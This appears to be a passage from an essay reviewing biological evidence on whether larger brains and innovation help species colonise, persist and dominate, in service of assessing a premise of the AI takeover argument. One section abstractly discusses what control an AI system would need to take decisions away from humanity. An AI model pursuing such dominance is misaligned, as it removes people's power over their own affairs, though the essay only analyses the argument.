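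Ants did better in larger groups, but people did not, and groups of people who could not communicate did worse than individuals. Large groups of ants kept moving in a consistent direction, which served as a short-term memory and helped them avoid repeating mistakes. They sometimes outperformed groups of people, but people did better on average.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this cognition. *Collective intelligence* (2024) adopts William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means and applies it to groups as well as individuals. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* (2021) warns against uncritically attributing psychological traits to something like an ant trail. It accepts that cognition can emerge from a group, but denies that a trail by itself amounts to a higher level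 of cognition.

There is a good case for counting a colony's problem-solving as cognitive capacity wherever the colony can take the same test as an individual. Capacity is what an animal can learn, remember and solve, and it would be odd to score a person on the T-shaped load but not a group of 80 ants. The brain size of a single ant would then be a poor proxy for what ants can do. But researchers would have to measure colony problem-solving separately from ecological success, or "colony intelligence" would become another name for whatever made ants abundant. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* proposes puzzles that can be scaled up or down for groups and individuals, which would be a start.

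Even then, ants would be weak evidence that intelligence brings dominance. Colonies probably solve problems that solitary insects cannot, and they are more abundant. But they also have division of labour, shared nests and workers that will die defending the colony. As with the crow and quail, any of these could explain the abundance without the problem-solving.

### Emus, rats and mosquitoes

Humans are the clearest example of a species with control, but even they lack it in some areas. Their influence is enormous. Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed to the loss of about half of all large land mammal species between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, when there were far fewer humans than today. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals had a total body weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly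 the same as people and their domesticated mammals. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million.

Much of this was a side effect of hunting and farming. Deliberate attempts at eradication have a more mixed record. People eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, and have cleared rats from many islands, but they have not eliminated rats or mosquitoes worldwide, or most of the pathogens that infect humans. Technology can also make eradication harder. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* (2026) notes that more and faster transport makes diseases and the animals that carry them more likely to spread.

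The best-known failure happened in Western Australia in 1932, after about 20,000 emus had moved onto wheat farms. The government sent soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. At a dam where more than 1,000 birds were approaching, a gun jammed after 12 kills and the other birds scattered. The emus split into small groups that were hard to hit. After about a month the commander claimed 986 confirmed kills from 9,860 rounds, and the campaign ended with little effect on the population.

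In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's book of the same name, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses the episode to argue that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. He says that even groups of humans "using all their wiles and technology" can fail against less intelligent creatures. He exaggerates the technology, describing motorised units with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks. The soldiers mounted only one gun on one truck, which couldn't catch the birds and shook too much for the gunner to fire.

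*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. It also describes a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until there are too few females to sustain the population. On this view, human dominance is imperfect but grows as knowledge accumulates.

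What happened after the emu campaign supports MIRI's case. Australia kept up a bounty system that dated from 1923, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Fences also kept emus off farmland. The effort that failed in 1932 was small and poorly chosen, and a government that badly wanted to exterminate the emu could probably have done so. MIRI's case is weaker on rats. MIRI suggests that people could probably engineer a disease to kill all rats if they weren't worried about the consequences, but nobody has shown this, and the worry itself limits people's control. Rats live in human buildings and eat human food, so anything drastic enough to destroy them might hurt people too.

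The animals that best resist human control are not the most intelligent. Gorillas and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, but they depend heavily on human choices, unlike mosquitoes. Breeding rate, body size and the ability to hide seem to matter more than intelligence. Humans breed slowly, as gorillas do, but number more than eight billion and are spread over almost all the land on Earth.

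### The dominance that a takeover requires

The takeover argument concludes that AI systems could decide what happens to humans, so it requires dominance in the sense of control. Software that ran on every computer in the world would be established and abundant in a sense, but people could still switch it off. Chickens are also established and abundant, yet humans control them. An AI system would not need to become abundant before gaining control, just as the hunters who helped to exterminate mammoths made up only a tiny fraction of living mass.

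Competitive dominance is the closest to takeover, because controlling an opponent that resists requires winning at least some contests with it. But winning contests may not be enough. The Australian soldiers sent to cull emus in 1932 won every encounter, in the sense that only emus died, but did not achieve their aim. A takeover would require winning the contests that decide who holds power, and there might be few of them.

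Dominance by an AI system would not require complete control. People cannot get rid of rats, but rats have no say in what people build or where. Similarly, an AI system might take every important decision away from humanity even if it could not eliminate it.

Biologists have mostly measured other things, especially establishment and extinction risk. If large-brained species do better on those measures, that is evidence that cognitive capacity is useful to animals in many circumstances, as a defender of premise 3 would expect. But it would not by itself show that cognitive capacity gives one species power over another.

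## Colonising new places

Establishment is easier to test than most kinds of success because people have been introducing animals to new places for centuries. They have released deer for hunting, let pet parrots escape and carried lizards across oceans in cargo. Records of these introductions include failures, which maps of where species live leave out, so researchers can compare species that founded a self-sustaining population with species whose introduced populations died out.

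Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, point out that releasing vertebrates into new regions as an experiment is generally neither practical nor ethical. Researchers use historical records of introductions instead, but people did not choose the species or the destinations at random. If people had mostly sent large-brained animals to places that are easy to invade, large brains would look more useful than they are. Introductions of the same species, or to the same island, are also not independent evidence. Researchers therefore have to adjust for both region and shared ancestry.

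To become invasive, a species must pass through four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread (Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting, 2020, *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?*). A trait may help at one stage and hurt at another. For example, a bold animal may be more likely to climb into a cargo container, but border inspectors may also be more likely to notice it (Bezzina, Amiel and Shine, 2014, *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*). Most of the large studies start at release and test only establishment.

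### The number released

Propagule pressure is how many individuals people introduce to a place, and how often. A small group is more likely to die out through bad luck, even where the food and climate suit it. One storm might kill all the females, or its members might fail to find mates.

A simple invented model shows how numbers and ability interact. Suppose that each founding pair has a probability p of leaving a lasting line of descendants, whatever happens to the other pairs. If people release n pairs, the population fails only if every line fails, so

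chance of establishment = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Pairs released | Each pair has a 2% chance | Each pair has a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 34% |
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
| 100 | 87% | 98% |

If extra cognitive capacity doubled each pair's chance of founding a population from 2% to 4%, ten clever pairs would do about as well as twenty ordinary ones. The benefit would be large in a small release but would become minor as the number of pairs grew. Real pairs are not independent, since they share weather and their offspring need one another as mates, but the general pattern holds.

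### Birds

The first study of this kind, *Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand* (Sol and Lefebvre, 2000), found that the successful species tended to have larger brains for their body size and more feeding innovations. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) extended the test to the whole world, covering 645 introductions of 195 species. Species with larger brains for their body size were again more likely to establish themselves.

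They then used path analysis to investigate whether large brains help birds by making them more inventive or only accompany some other useful trait. This method fits a set of regressions along a proposed chain of causes and checks how well the chain matches the data. The results favoured a chain in which larger brains lead to more innovation, and innovation helps birds become established. Szabo and colleagues summarise the finding as an effect of cognitive ability and not of other mechanisms. The path analysis is stronger evidence than a correlation between brain size and success, but it assumes the direction of each causal link and cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

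Wang and Liu later assembled a much larger set of records, with 12,269 introductions of 247 bird species to 199 countries or regions. About 81% of the introductions succeeded. They used innovation in place of brain size, and set it against five rival explanations:

- propagule pressure
- the difference in climate between the old home and the new one
- the number of other alien groups already living there
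- how the species spreads its reproduction over its lifetime
- the range of habitats it uses

Propagule pressure had the highest t-value (3.6), followed by innovation (3.1), but the gap is small, so their order is uncertain. A t-value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Climate mismatch reduced success (−2.1), and the other three factors made no detectable difference. New techniques predicted success somewhat better than new foods did (3.2 against 2.5). This fits a cognitive explanation, because technical innovations were the kind associated with puzzle-solving in the captive songbirds that Audet and colleagues tested.

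How much difference does innovation make? Wang and Liu give the fitted line as

success rate = 0.57 + 0.07 × (innovation score).

The meaning of 0.07 depends on the units of the score, which the main text of the paper leaves unclear. It defines innovation as a count of reports, but also describes rescaling the predictors to a mean of zero so that their effects could be compared. If the score is a count, the line predicts a success rate of 57% for a species with no recorded innovations, 64% for a species with one, 99% for a species with six and an impossible 106% for a species with seven. Straight lines sometimes overshoot like this, so the score could still be a count, but that reading is hard to use.

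The score is probably in standard deviations, the usual unit after rescaling. A standard deviation measures how far species typically differ from the average.

| Innovation score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 50% |
| Average | 57% |
| One standard deviation above average | 64% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 71% |

On this reading, a clearly inventive species gains about seven extra successes per hundred introductions over an average one. The t-value implies a margin of error running from roughly three extra successes to eleven. That is a real advantage but a modest one, and many uninventive species would still settle while many inventive ones failed. (The average species does worse here than the 81% for all records because each species counts once in the regression, however many times people released it.)

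Some of the correlation could also arise because observers see more of successful species and so record more of their innovations. These innovation counts were not corrected for research effort, and Wang and Liu do not mention excluding innovations that observers saw after a species had established itself abroad.

Their data also fit poorly with the 2005 path analysis. Brain size and innovation were unrelated in the 144 introduced species with known brain sizes, so brain size could hardly have affected establishment through innovation. The crude innovation counts may explain why no relationship appeared. Until somebody repeats the path analysis on the larger set of birds with corrected counts, the claim that large brains help birds establish themselves by making them more inventive rests mainly on the earlier data.

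### Mammals, reptiles and amphibians

For mammals, Sol and colleagues defined an introduction as a release onto an island, or into a mainland state, outside the species' native range. They dropped releases less than 20 years old, because the outcome might still be uncertain, and kept only those with a record of how many animals were released. They had more than 440 introductions of 66 species with known brain sizes, and about 77% of these introductions succeeded.

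Absolute brain mass had no detectable relationship with success, but relative brain size did, with a p-value of 0.029. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) When the team accounted for the number of animals released and the variety of habitats each species uses, the estimated effect of brain size grew by about a third and its p-value fell to 0.005, so larger releases of brainier species don't seem to explain the relationship. The number released still had the most certain effect. Annual fecundity, mating system and the size of the native range had no detectable effect.

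This study also avoids the weakness of the crow and quail example, in which one difference between two families produced the whole correlation. Sol and colleagues compared each mammal's brain with the brains of other mammals in its order, so a deer counted as large-brained only in comparison with other hoofed mammals. The result held when they removed *Cervus*, the deer genus people have introduced most often, along with every species introduced only once, although the p-value rose to 0.045.

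A large brain might help a founding population survive in two ways. Animals that learn quickly may find food and avoid unfamiliar predators, so that births exceed deaths. Large-brained animals may also live longer, which would make a small group less likely to die out through a run of bad luck. Both ideas belong to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains protect populations from environmental change by allowing flexible behaviour.

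Reptiles and amphibians are a useful further test because their brains are much smaller. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) analysed 561 introductions of 72 species. Its analysis allowed the effect of relative brain size to differ among seven regions and controlled for the number of separate attempts to introduce a species to each place. A positive slope in the table means larger-brained species did better.

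| Region | Slope for relative brain size | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Africa south of the Sahara | +3.3 | No |
| Central and South America | +3.0 | Yes |
| South and Southeast Asia | +2.6 | No |
| Pacific islands | +1.4 | No |
| North America | +0.65 | Yes |
| Europe, North Africa and northern Asia | +0.28 | Yes |
| Australasia | −1.4 | Yes |

The slope is positive in six of the seven regions, which Amiel and colleagues describe as the same pattern, but only three of those six slopes are clearly different from zero. The African and Asian slopes are especially weak evidence because the records contain only two failures for Africa and one for Asia. In Australasia, small-brained species clearly did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food and other resources are scarce there, which would favour animals that need less energy. This explanation is plausible, but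 they offered it after seeing the result, and nobody seems to have tested it on introduced reptiles elsewhere.

Amiel and colleagues also compared 16 families and found that those with larger relative brains were better colonists. The reason is less clear. Reptiles and amphibians lack a direct equivalent of the forebrain regions to which biologists attribute flexible behaviour in birds and mammals. Amiel and colleagues accept that a larger brain might help a frog or lizard by sharpening its senses or improving its control of movement, without improving learning or problem-solving. In that case, their result would support the value of big brains but provide little evidence about the value of intelligence.

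### Fishes, parrots and crows

In a 2007 study of introduced fishes, John Drake, an ecologist at the University of Georgia, found no relationship between relative brain size and establishment. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, this held across all 39 species in one of the analyses. Drake concluded that the link between brain size and establishment "is not universal". However, in 126 introductions of 14 species, fishes that bear live young or guard their eggs established more often than fishes that leave their eggs unguarded, as UGA's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species* also reports. Fishes that produce more eggs established less often, perhaps because caring for young matters more than producing many.

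There is some evidence that brain size matters in fishes. Szabo and colleagues cite experiments in which fish bred for larger brains did better at a learning task involving numbers. But the reviewers add that natural selection may not change fish brains in the same way, and that any link between brain size and ability in wild fishes could be much weaker.

Parrots seem a good test of the cognitive buffer because they have large brains, solve problems well, and have founded colonies from escaped pets in cities around the world. Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, used birdwatchers' records of 73 species in one country to compare the 25 that had bred there with the rest. Neither relative brain size (p = 0.341) nor body mass (p = 0.381) predicted which species bred. The only significant factor was how long ago people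 first saw the species in the country (p = 0.002).

This is a weak test, and Dickinson and colleagues call their model "cursory". It leaves out the number of founders, the local temperature and the birds' breeding rate. The species list also lacks brain measurements for nine of the 25 breeding parrots, including six from one genus, *Psittacara*. Despite their result, Dickinson and colleagues still attribute the success of parrots partly to intelligence. That is consistent if they mean that parrots as a group do better than other birds, but a comparison among parrots cannot show this.

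Crows raise the same difficulty. They flew to islands without help from people, and have colonised remote Pacific islands at least four separate times. Jønsson, Fabre and Irestedt (2012), in *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens*, built a family tree of all 40 species of crows and ravens and had brain sizes for about 30 of them. Brain size did not differ detectably between island and mainland species (p = 0.46), and it did not predict innovation or tool use. Unlike the introduction records, a list of island crows leaves out failed colonisations, so nobody knows how many flocks arrived and died out.

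Jønsson and colleagues point out that all crows have large brains for their size, and suggest that their common ancestor already had whatever ability the group needed. They add that an island may have little food but no close competitors, so the lack of competition could partly make up for the lack of food for a newcomer.

A defender of the cognitive buffer can fairly say that the parrot and crow studies compare clever birds with other clever birds, a range so narrow that a weak effect would be hard to see. But a sceptic could use the same data to argue that crows and parrots succeed because of some other shared advantage, such as strong flight or a broad diet, and not because of their brains. The mammal study is the best reply to the sceptic, because it found an effect within orders. The fishes are harder for the defender to explain, because the expected pattern did not appear even though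 the group is large and varied.

### Testing the colonists themselves

Brain size and innovation counts are indirect measures, so some researchers have tested successful colonists directly. The delicate skink and the common garden skink are small Australian lizards of the genus *Lampropholis*. They live side by side around Sydney, eat the same kinds of insects and lay about three eggs at a time. Inspectors have found both in goods entering New Zealand, but only the delicate skink has founded populations overseas, in New Zealand, in Hawaii and on Lord Howe Island.

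Bezzina and colleagues predicted that the delicate skink, the successful colonist, would be the better learner. They caught 16 lizards of each species and put each one in a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always at the end of the same arm. Both species got faster at reaching the cricket, but the delicate skink was consistently slower than the other species.

Both results mostly reflected time spent motionless rather than learning. The lizards were no more likely to turn the right way on the last day than on the first. They got faster only because they froze less, and the delicate skink was slower because it froze more. Once the team allowed for time spent motionless, the difference between the species disappeared. The delicate skink prefers plant cover and may have disliked the open maze. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that the better colonist is cleverer,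 but it could not have revealed a difference in learning ability because neither species learned the task.

In other comparisons, the colonising species performed better. Szabo and colleagues describe an experiment with crayfish in Italy, in which researchers paired the smell of goldfish with chemicals from a crushed crayfish, which signal danger. After a day's exposure, the native species avoided the goldfish smell for less than two weeks, while an invader from North America still avoided it after three weeks. In another experiment, invasive green crabs learned where to find a buried mussel faster than native blue crabs did. Introduced common mynas opened food containers faster than noisy miners, a native Australian bird, and used a wider variety of movements to do it.

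Results are more mixed when more species take part. Researchers offered a food container to seven species of wild birds in Australia, including two notorious invaders, mynas and European starlings. Both did well, but the best solver was the native Australian raven. Grey squirrels, which are invasive in Britain, were more likely than native red squirrels to solve both an easy puzzle and a hard one, but the red squirrels that solved the hard one did so more efficiently. Fruit flies from an introduced population in Chile were no better than European flies at learning where to lay their eggs, but they laid more eggs.

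Using native species as the comparison is flawed, because living where it evolved doesn't mean a species has failed to colonise other places. A native raven might do very well if people released it in Europe. The informative comparison is between introduced species that settled and those that died out. The skink experiment comes close, since both species have travelled as stowaways, but most of the others do not. Szabo and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated a direct link between cognition, its benefits for survival and breeding, and success in invading. They propose measuring animals' cognitive abilities before releasing populations on small islands, which would be a proper experiment.

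### Moving into cities

A bird that moves from farmland into a city also enters a new environment, usually without anyone carrying it there. Carrete and Tella (2011), in *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size*, studied a recently founded South American city that birds were still moving into. They drove towards birds in the surrounding countryside and recorded how close the car came before each one fled. They then rated how far each of 42 species had moved into the city.

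Bird species with larger brains relative to body size were better at colonising towns. A species' average fear of an approaching car made no difference, but species in which some individuals fled early and others late were more likely to have urban populations. In all 20 species that lived in both town and country, the town birds let the car come closer before fleeing than the country birds did.

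When Carrete and Tella put brain size and variation in fear into the same model, brain size no longer had a detectable effect (p = 0.86). Their path analysis supported an explanation in which individuals of large-brained species vary more in fear, and the calmest ones move into town. Earlier work on burrowing owls had shown that each owl's fear stays much the same over time. So a large-brained species might succeed in a city because some of its members are already calm, even if none have learned to ignore traffic. Carrete and Tella could not rule out some habituation, and this part of the analysis covered only 21 species, with a p-value of 0.049 for variation in fear. The evidence is tentative, but it suggests that larger brains could be linked to urban success without innovation playing a part.

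In *How cognitively demanding is the urban niche?*, Johnson-Ulrich and Forss (2025) argue that city life does not necessarily demand more intelligence. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because animals in cities face traffic, strange foods and unfamiliar buildings. But flexible behaviour may help a species to enter a city even if the city is then an easier place to live than the forest or the savannah. A rubbish heap, for example, supplies food every day, and the animal does not have to hunt for it.

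Researchers gave spotted hyenas a box of meat with four doors, so that an animal could find up to four ways in. Hyenas from natural habitat found the most solutions. Those from an established city and those from an area still being developed did worse, by about the same amount. Johnson-Ulrich and Forss suggest that scavenging had reduced the need to invent and to hunt in groups. Animals used to bins and bird feeders may also have an unfair advantage in such tests, because a puzzle box resembles those objects more than anything in the wild.

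Researchers compared native and introduced populations of grey squirrels, in both town and country, and found that all four groups solved problems about equally well. If a new environment made squirrels better at solving problems, the introduced and urban squirrels should have done better. It is more likely that grey squirrels had the ability before they moved, which supports the claim that cognitive capacity aids colonisation. But if cities are easy to live in, then living in one is poor evidence that an animal can cope with hard problems.

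### Settling in and taking over

Dickinson and colleagues call a species naturalised once it has a self-sustaining population in a new place, and invasive only if it also spreads rapidly and causes harm. Parrots in American cities are mostly just naturalised. They may compete with native birds for resources, but biologists currently consider the effect minor. Other introduced species displace native ones, as grey squirrels have done to red squirrels in Britain. A study of whether introduced species become established counts both outcomes as success, so it cannot show whether cognitive capacity helps a species displace native species or only live alongside them.

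People, rather than the animals' own cleverness, determined which species were introduced and in what numbers, whether by choice or through carelessness. The number of animals introduced was the best predictor of establishment in the largest bird study and in mammals. Intelligence can still influence which species people move, as it does with parrots. International traders moved more than 16 million parrots between 1975 and 2016, and half of the ten most traded genera now have well-established populations in the United States. People want parrots partly because they are clever, so their intelligence may have helped them colonise the country by making them attractive as pets, but that is very different from giving them power over the people who bought them.

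## Avoiding extinction

Parrots have founded colonies in cities around the world, yet many parrot species are at risk of extinction in their native ranges. A species that settles easily in new places may still cope badly with threats in its native range, so persistence needs separate evidence. For living species, researchers use the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, which sorts species that survive in the wild into five main categories of risk, from "least concern" to "critically endangered". For fossil species, they record whether and when each one died out.

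### Two predictions about large brains

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that large-brained species are safer from extinction. As González-Lagos, Sol and Reader explain in *Large-brained mammals live longer* (2010), a large brain needs a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow, so animals that have one start breeding late. If the brain helps them deal with unfamiliar problems, fewer of them will die each year. They then breed for more years, which can partly make up for the late start.

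Their data on 493 mammal species fit this account. Mammals with large brains for their body size lived longer and bred for longer. The relationship held after the team allowed for diet, habitat, metabolic rate, other life-history traits and how much biologists had studied each species. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), Sol, Székely and colleagues similarly found that adults of large-brained bird species had lower death rates in the wild. González-Lagos and colleagues also cite a study of British birds in which species with relatively large brains were less likely to have declined.

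A population of long-lived animals can still die out if too few young replace the adults that die. The rival hypothesis is that large brains make populations vulnerable to extinction by slowing reproduction. Isler and Van Schaik (2009), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, found that a species' maximum population growth rate falls as brain size rises, because longer lives only partly compensate for slower breeding. They argue that each lineage therefore faces a "grey ceiling", a brain size beyond which the population grows so slowly that extinction becomes very likely.

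### From brain growth to slow recovery

The costs begin with energy. According to Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, the adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. Growing brains need an even larger share, sometimes more than half of a young animal's intake. That leaves less energy for growing the rest of the body, so the animal matures later. (Guppies that researchers bred for larger brains also had fewer offspring.)

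Mammal mothers supply much of the energy for their offspring's brain growth, first through the placenta and then through milk. In *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, Barton and Capellini (2011) found that evolutionary increases in brain growth before birth went with longer gestation, and increases after birth went with longer lactation. Longer pregnancy or nursing usually delays the mother's next birth.

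*The Expensive Brain*, a comparison of a very large sample of mammals, reports that larger-brained species have larger newborns. They take longer to mature if they bear one well-developed infant at a time, and have smaller litters if they bear several helpless young. In both groups, larger-brained species produce fewer young per year than their smaller-brained relatives. Large-brained mammals also tend to live at lower densities, according to the British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest*.

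A simple invented model shows why slow breeding matters when something starts killing adults. Leave out the years that young animals take to mature, and

yearly growth factor = share of adults that survive + new breeders per adult.

The population grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table compares a fast-breeding species with a slow-breeding one whose large brain lets it switch to new foods.

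| Situation | Fast breeder | Slow breeder with a large brain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 |
| Hunters kill a tenth of the adults that would have survived | 0.54 + 0.60 = 1.14 | 0.81 + 0.15 = 0.96 |
| The usual food disappears, which halves survival for animals that cannot switch | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 |

In ordinary years, the fast breeder recovers from the loss of half its population in about four years, and the slow breeder in about fourteen. Hunting sends the slow breeder into decline while the fast breeder keeps growing, and loss of food does the reverse. Both hypotheses about how brains affect populations can therefore be right, since a large brain can raise survival while lowering reproduction. Which effect is larger depends on the species and the threat it faces.

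In some animals, a large brain slows reproduction much less because the mother has help. Isler and Van Schaik found that population growth does not fall steeply with brain size among mammals that breed cooperatively, or among most birds with helpless chicks, where animals other than the mother also bring food. Heldstab and colleagues report that larger brains in mammals are associated with care from fathers but not with care from other helpers, perhaps because fathers help more reliably. If this is right, large brains should endanger mammals more often than birds.

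### Inventive birds

A 2020 study compared the database of bird innovations with the Red List. Of 8,641 species, the 1,248 with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk of extinction than the rest. Among those 1,248, risk also fell as innovation rate rose. In a separate comparison of 8,012 species, innovators were more likely to have stable or growing populations.

The analysis adjusted for shared ancestry, region, body size, generation length, diet, range of habitats, migration, life on islands and presence in cities. It also adjusted for the number of papers about each species, and most results held when the team dropped species with ten papers or fewer. These steps reduce the database's bias towards abundant birds but may not remove it, because a biologist can write several papers about a rare bird's nests or genes without seeing it feed very often.

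Eating new foods and using new techniques were associated with lower extinction risk to a similar extent. This weakens the case for a strongly cognitive explanation, because only new techniques were associated with puzzle-solving in Audet and colleagues' songbirds. The result fits the broader claim that flexible behaviour protects birds, but it doesn't show that problem-solving is what protects them.

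The team then asked whether innovation helps against habitat destruction, overexploitation (mainly hunting and trapping) and invasive species. It could not study each threat in isolation because 1,406 of the 2,593 bird species that faced at least one of them faced two or three, so it compared species exposed to a threat with species not exposed to it. Innovation reduced the effect of habitat destruction on extinction risk, but it did not detectably change the effects of overexploitation or invasive species.

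A bird that can find new food has an advantage when loggers remove the trees it fed in, but that skill is little use against a hunter with a gun or a rat that eats its eggs. The database covers only feeding, so it would miss a species that quickly learned to avoid people. The pattern also makes observation bias somewhat less of a concern. If innovators looked safer only because people rarely see scarce birds, the link should not depend much on what made the birds scarce.

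### Large-brained mammals

Researchers have no innovation counts on this scale for mammals, so they use brain size instead. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 species from 21 orders. They used path analysis, which Sol and colleagues had applied to introduced birds, and adjusted it for shared ancestry. They compared 36 possible causal chains linking body size, brain size, breeding, population density and Red List category.

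The chains that fitted the data best linked brain size to extinction risk through breeding. For a given body size, mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancy and later weaning went with a worse Red List category. Chains in which body size alone set the pace of breeding fitted very poorly, so the link between brain size and extinction risk was not just an effect of body size.

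If the cognitive buffer worked, large-brained mammals should be safer than small-brained ones that breed at the same pace. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found neither a direct benefit of this kind nor a direct harm, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the indirect harm. In one version of the analysis, the estimated direct effect of brain mass was 0.41 (positive numbers mean higher risk), with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.11. The effect of gestation length on the same scale was 0.49. The data are therefore consistent with a direct benefit large enough to matter, or with a direct harm.

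Another limitation is that few species in the study faced habitat loss without exploitation. Hunting or other exploitation affected 228 of the 474 species, while only 40 suffered from habitat loss without it, and only 11 of those were in one of the three highest risk categories. Slow breeding was clearly associated with higher risk among the exploited species. No trait predicted risk among the 40, which is unsurprising with so few in danger. The study therefore provides little evidence about how brain size affects risk from habitat loss, the one threat against which innovation helped birds.

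Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues also analysed carnivores, primates and even-toed hoofed mammals separately, and in each of these orders larger brains again raised risk through slower breeding. In the 94 primates, larger brains were also associated with higher risk after the team allowed for breeding and population density. It isn't clear why, but larger-brained primates may face more threats, which the team's causal model did not include. *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* reports that among 92 primates, the number of different threats a species faced predicted its risk, though that analysis did not consider brain size.

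*Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) found the same overall pattern by a simpler method. Abelson measured museum specimens of 160 species from the Americas and also used data on more than 600 species worldwide. Mammals with larger brains relative to body size were more likely to be endangered, and the relationship was strongest in small species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues object that this analysis left out breeding and other traits already known to affect risk, so it could not show why brain size and endangerment were linked. Stanford University also notes, in *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, that cause and effect are not clear.

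Abelson had reached a different conclusion four years earlier. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* (2012) describes a conference talk in which he presented data on 147 North American mammals. Among those under about 10 kilograms, species with large brains for their size were less likely to be listed as endangered on the Red List. The later, published work used more species and deserves more weight, but its effect was strongest in small mammals, the same group in which the earlier data showed the opposite. This suggests that the result depends heavily on which species are sampled.

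### The fossil record

Large brains seem to have helped species avoid extinction before people transformed the planet. Abelson also studied 224 species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago and belonged to the carnivores, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and weasels. *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to go extinct in any given period. Among weasel-sized animals, a brain twice as large was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, but brain size made little difference in the largest tenth of species.

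Heldstab and colleagues note that newer lineages tend to have larger brains than the ones they came from. Newer species have also had less time to die out, so simply comparing extinct and living carnivores would make large brains look protective even if they had no effect on survival. Abelson reduces this problem by measuring extinction risk per period, but other changes over 40 million years, in diet or speed for example, could still have accompanied larger brains.

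*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) examines a more recent crisis, in which many of the world's largest land animals disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon*. Dembitzer and colleagues compared 50 extinct mammal species with 291 living ones. Brains do not fossilise, so the researchers estimated brain size from the volume of the space inside the skull.

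The living species had larger brains for their body size, but the size of the difference depended strongly on how the team accounted for shared ancestry.

| What the comparison allows for | How much larger the survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| Body size | 83% |
| Body size and taxonomic order | 53% |
| Body size and the whole family tree | 14% |

Much of the 83% comes from a few groups, as in the crow and quail example. Sloths, armadillos and their relatives, the marsupial order that includes kangaroos and *Diprotodon*, and an extinct South American order of hoofed animals all had small brains, and almost all of their large members died out. The largest extinct ground sloth in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living member of its order, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. These groups lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were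 most severe. Animals there had never met human hunters before, and some researchers think the climate also changed more sharply there. Small brains might have been one reason for these groups' losses, or they might just have been common in the places where the most animals died.

The 14% figure is a better guide to the effect of brain size because the analysis behind it treats related species as only partly independent. Dembitzer and colleagues also tested how well brain size predicted which species died out. A model using body mass alone had an R² of 0.81, meaning it accounted for 81% of the variation in outcomes. Adding brain size raised the R² only to 0.84. They conclude that body mass was clearly the most important factor.

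Brain size may have mattered more than the small rise in R² suggests. Small mammals rarely died out, so body mass already separated most extinct species from surviving ones and left little for any other trait to explain. The model with brain size also fitted clearly better on a measure that penalises extra variables. Taken at face value, its coefficients imply that a brain 14% larger at the same body mass would roughly halve a species' odds of extinction. However, the dataset contains only 50 extinct species, so measuring a few more skulls could change this estimate a good deal.

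Dembitzer and colleagues argue that the survival of large-brained species is evidence against the idea that large brains endanger mammals by slowing their breeding. Their models did not include gestation or weaning, so they could not measure the effect of slower breeding separately. The result suggests that large brains did mammals more good than harm in this period, the opposite of what Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in living mammals.

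### What changed

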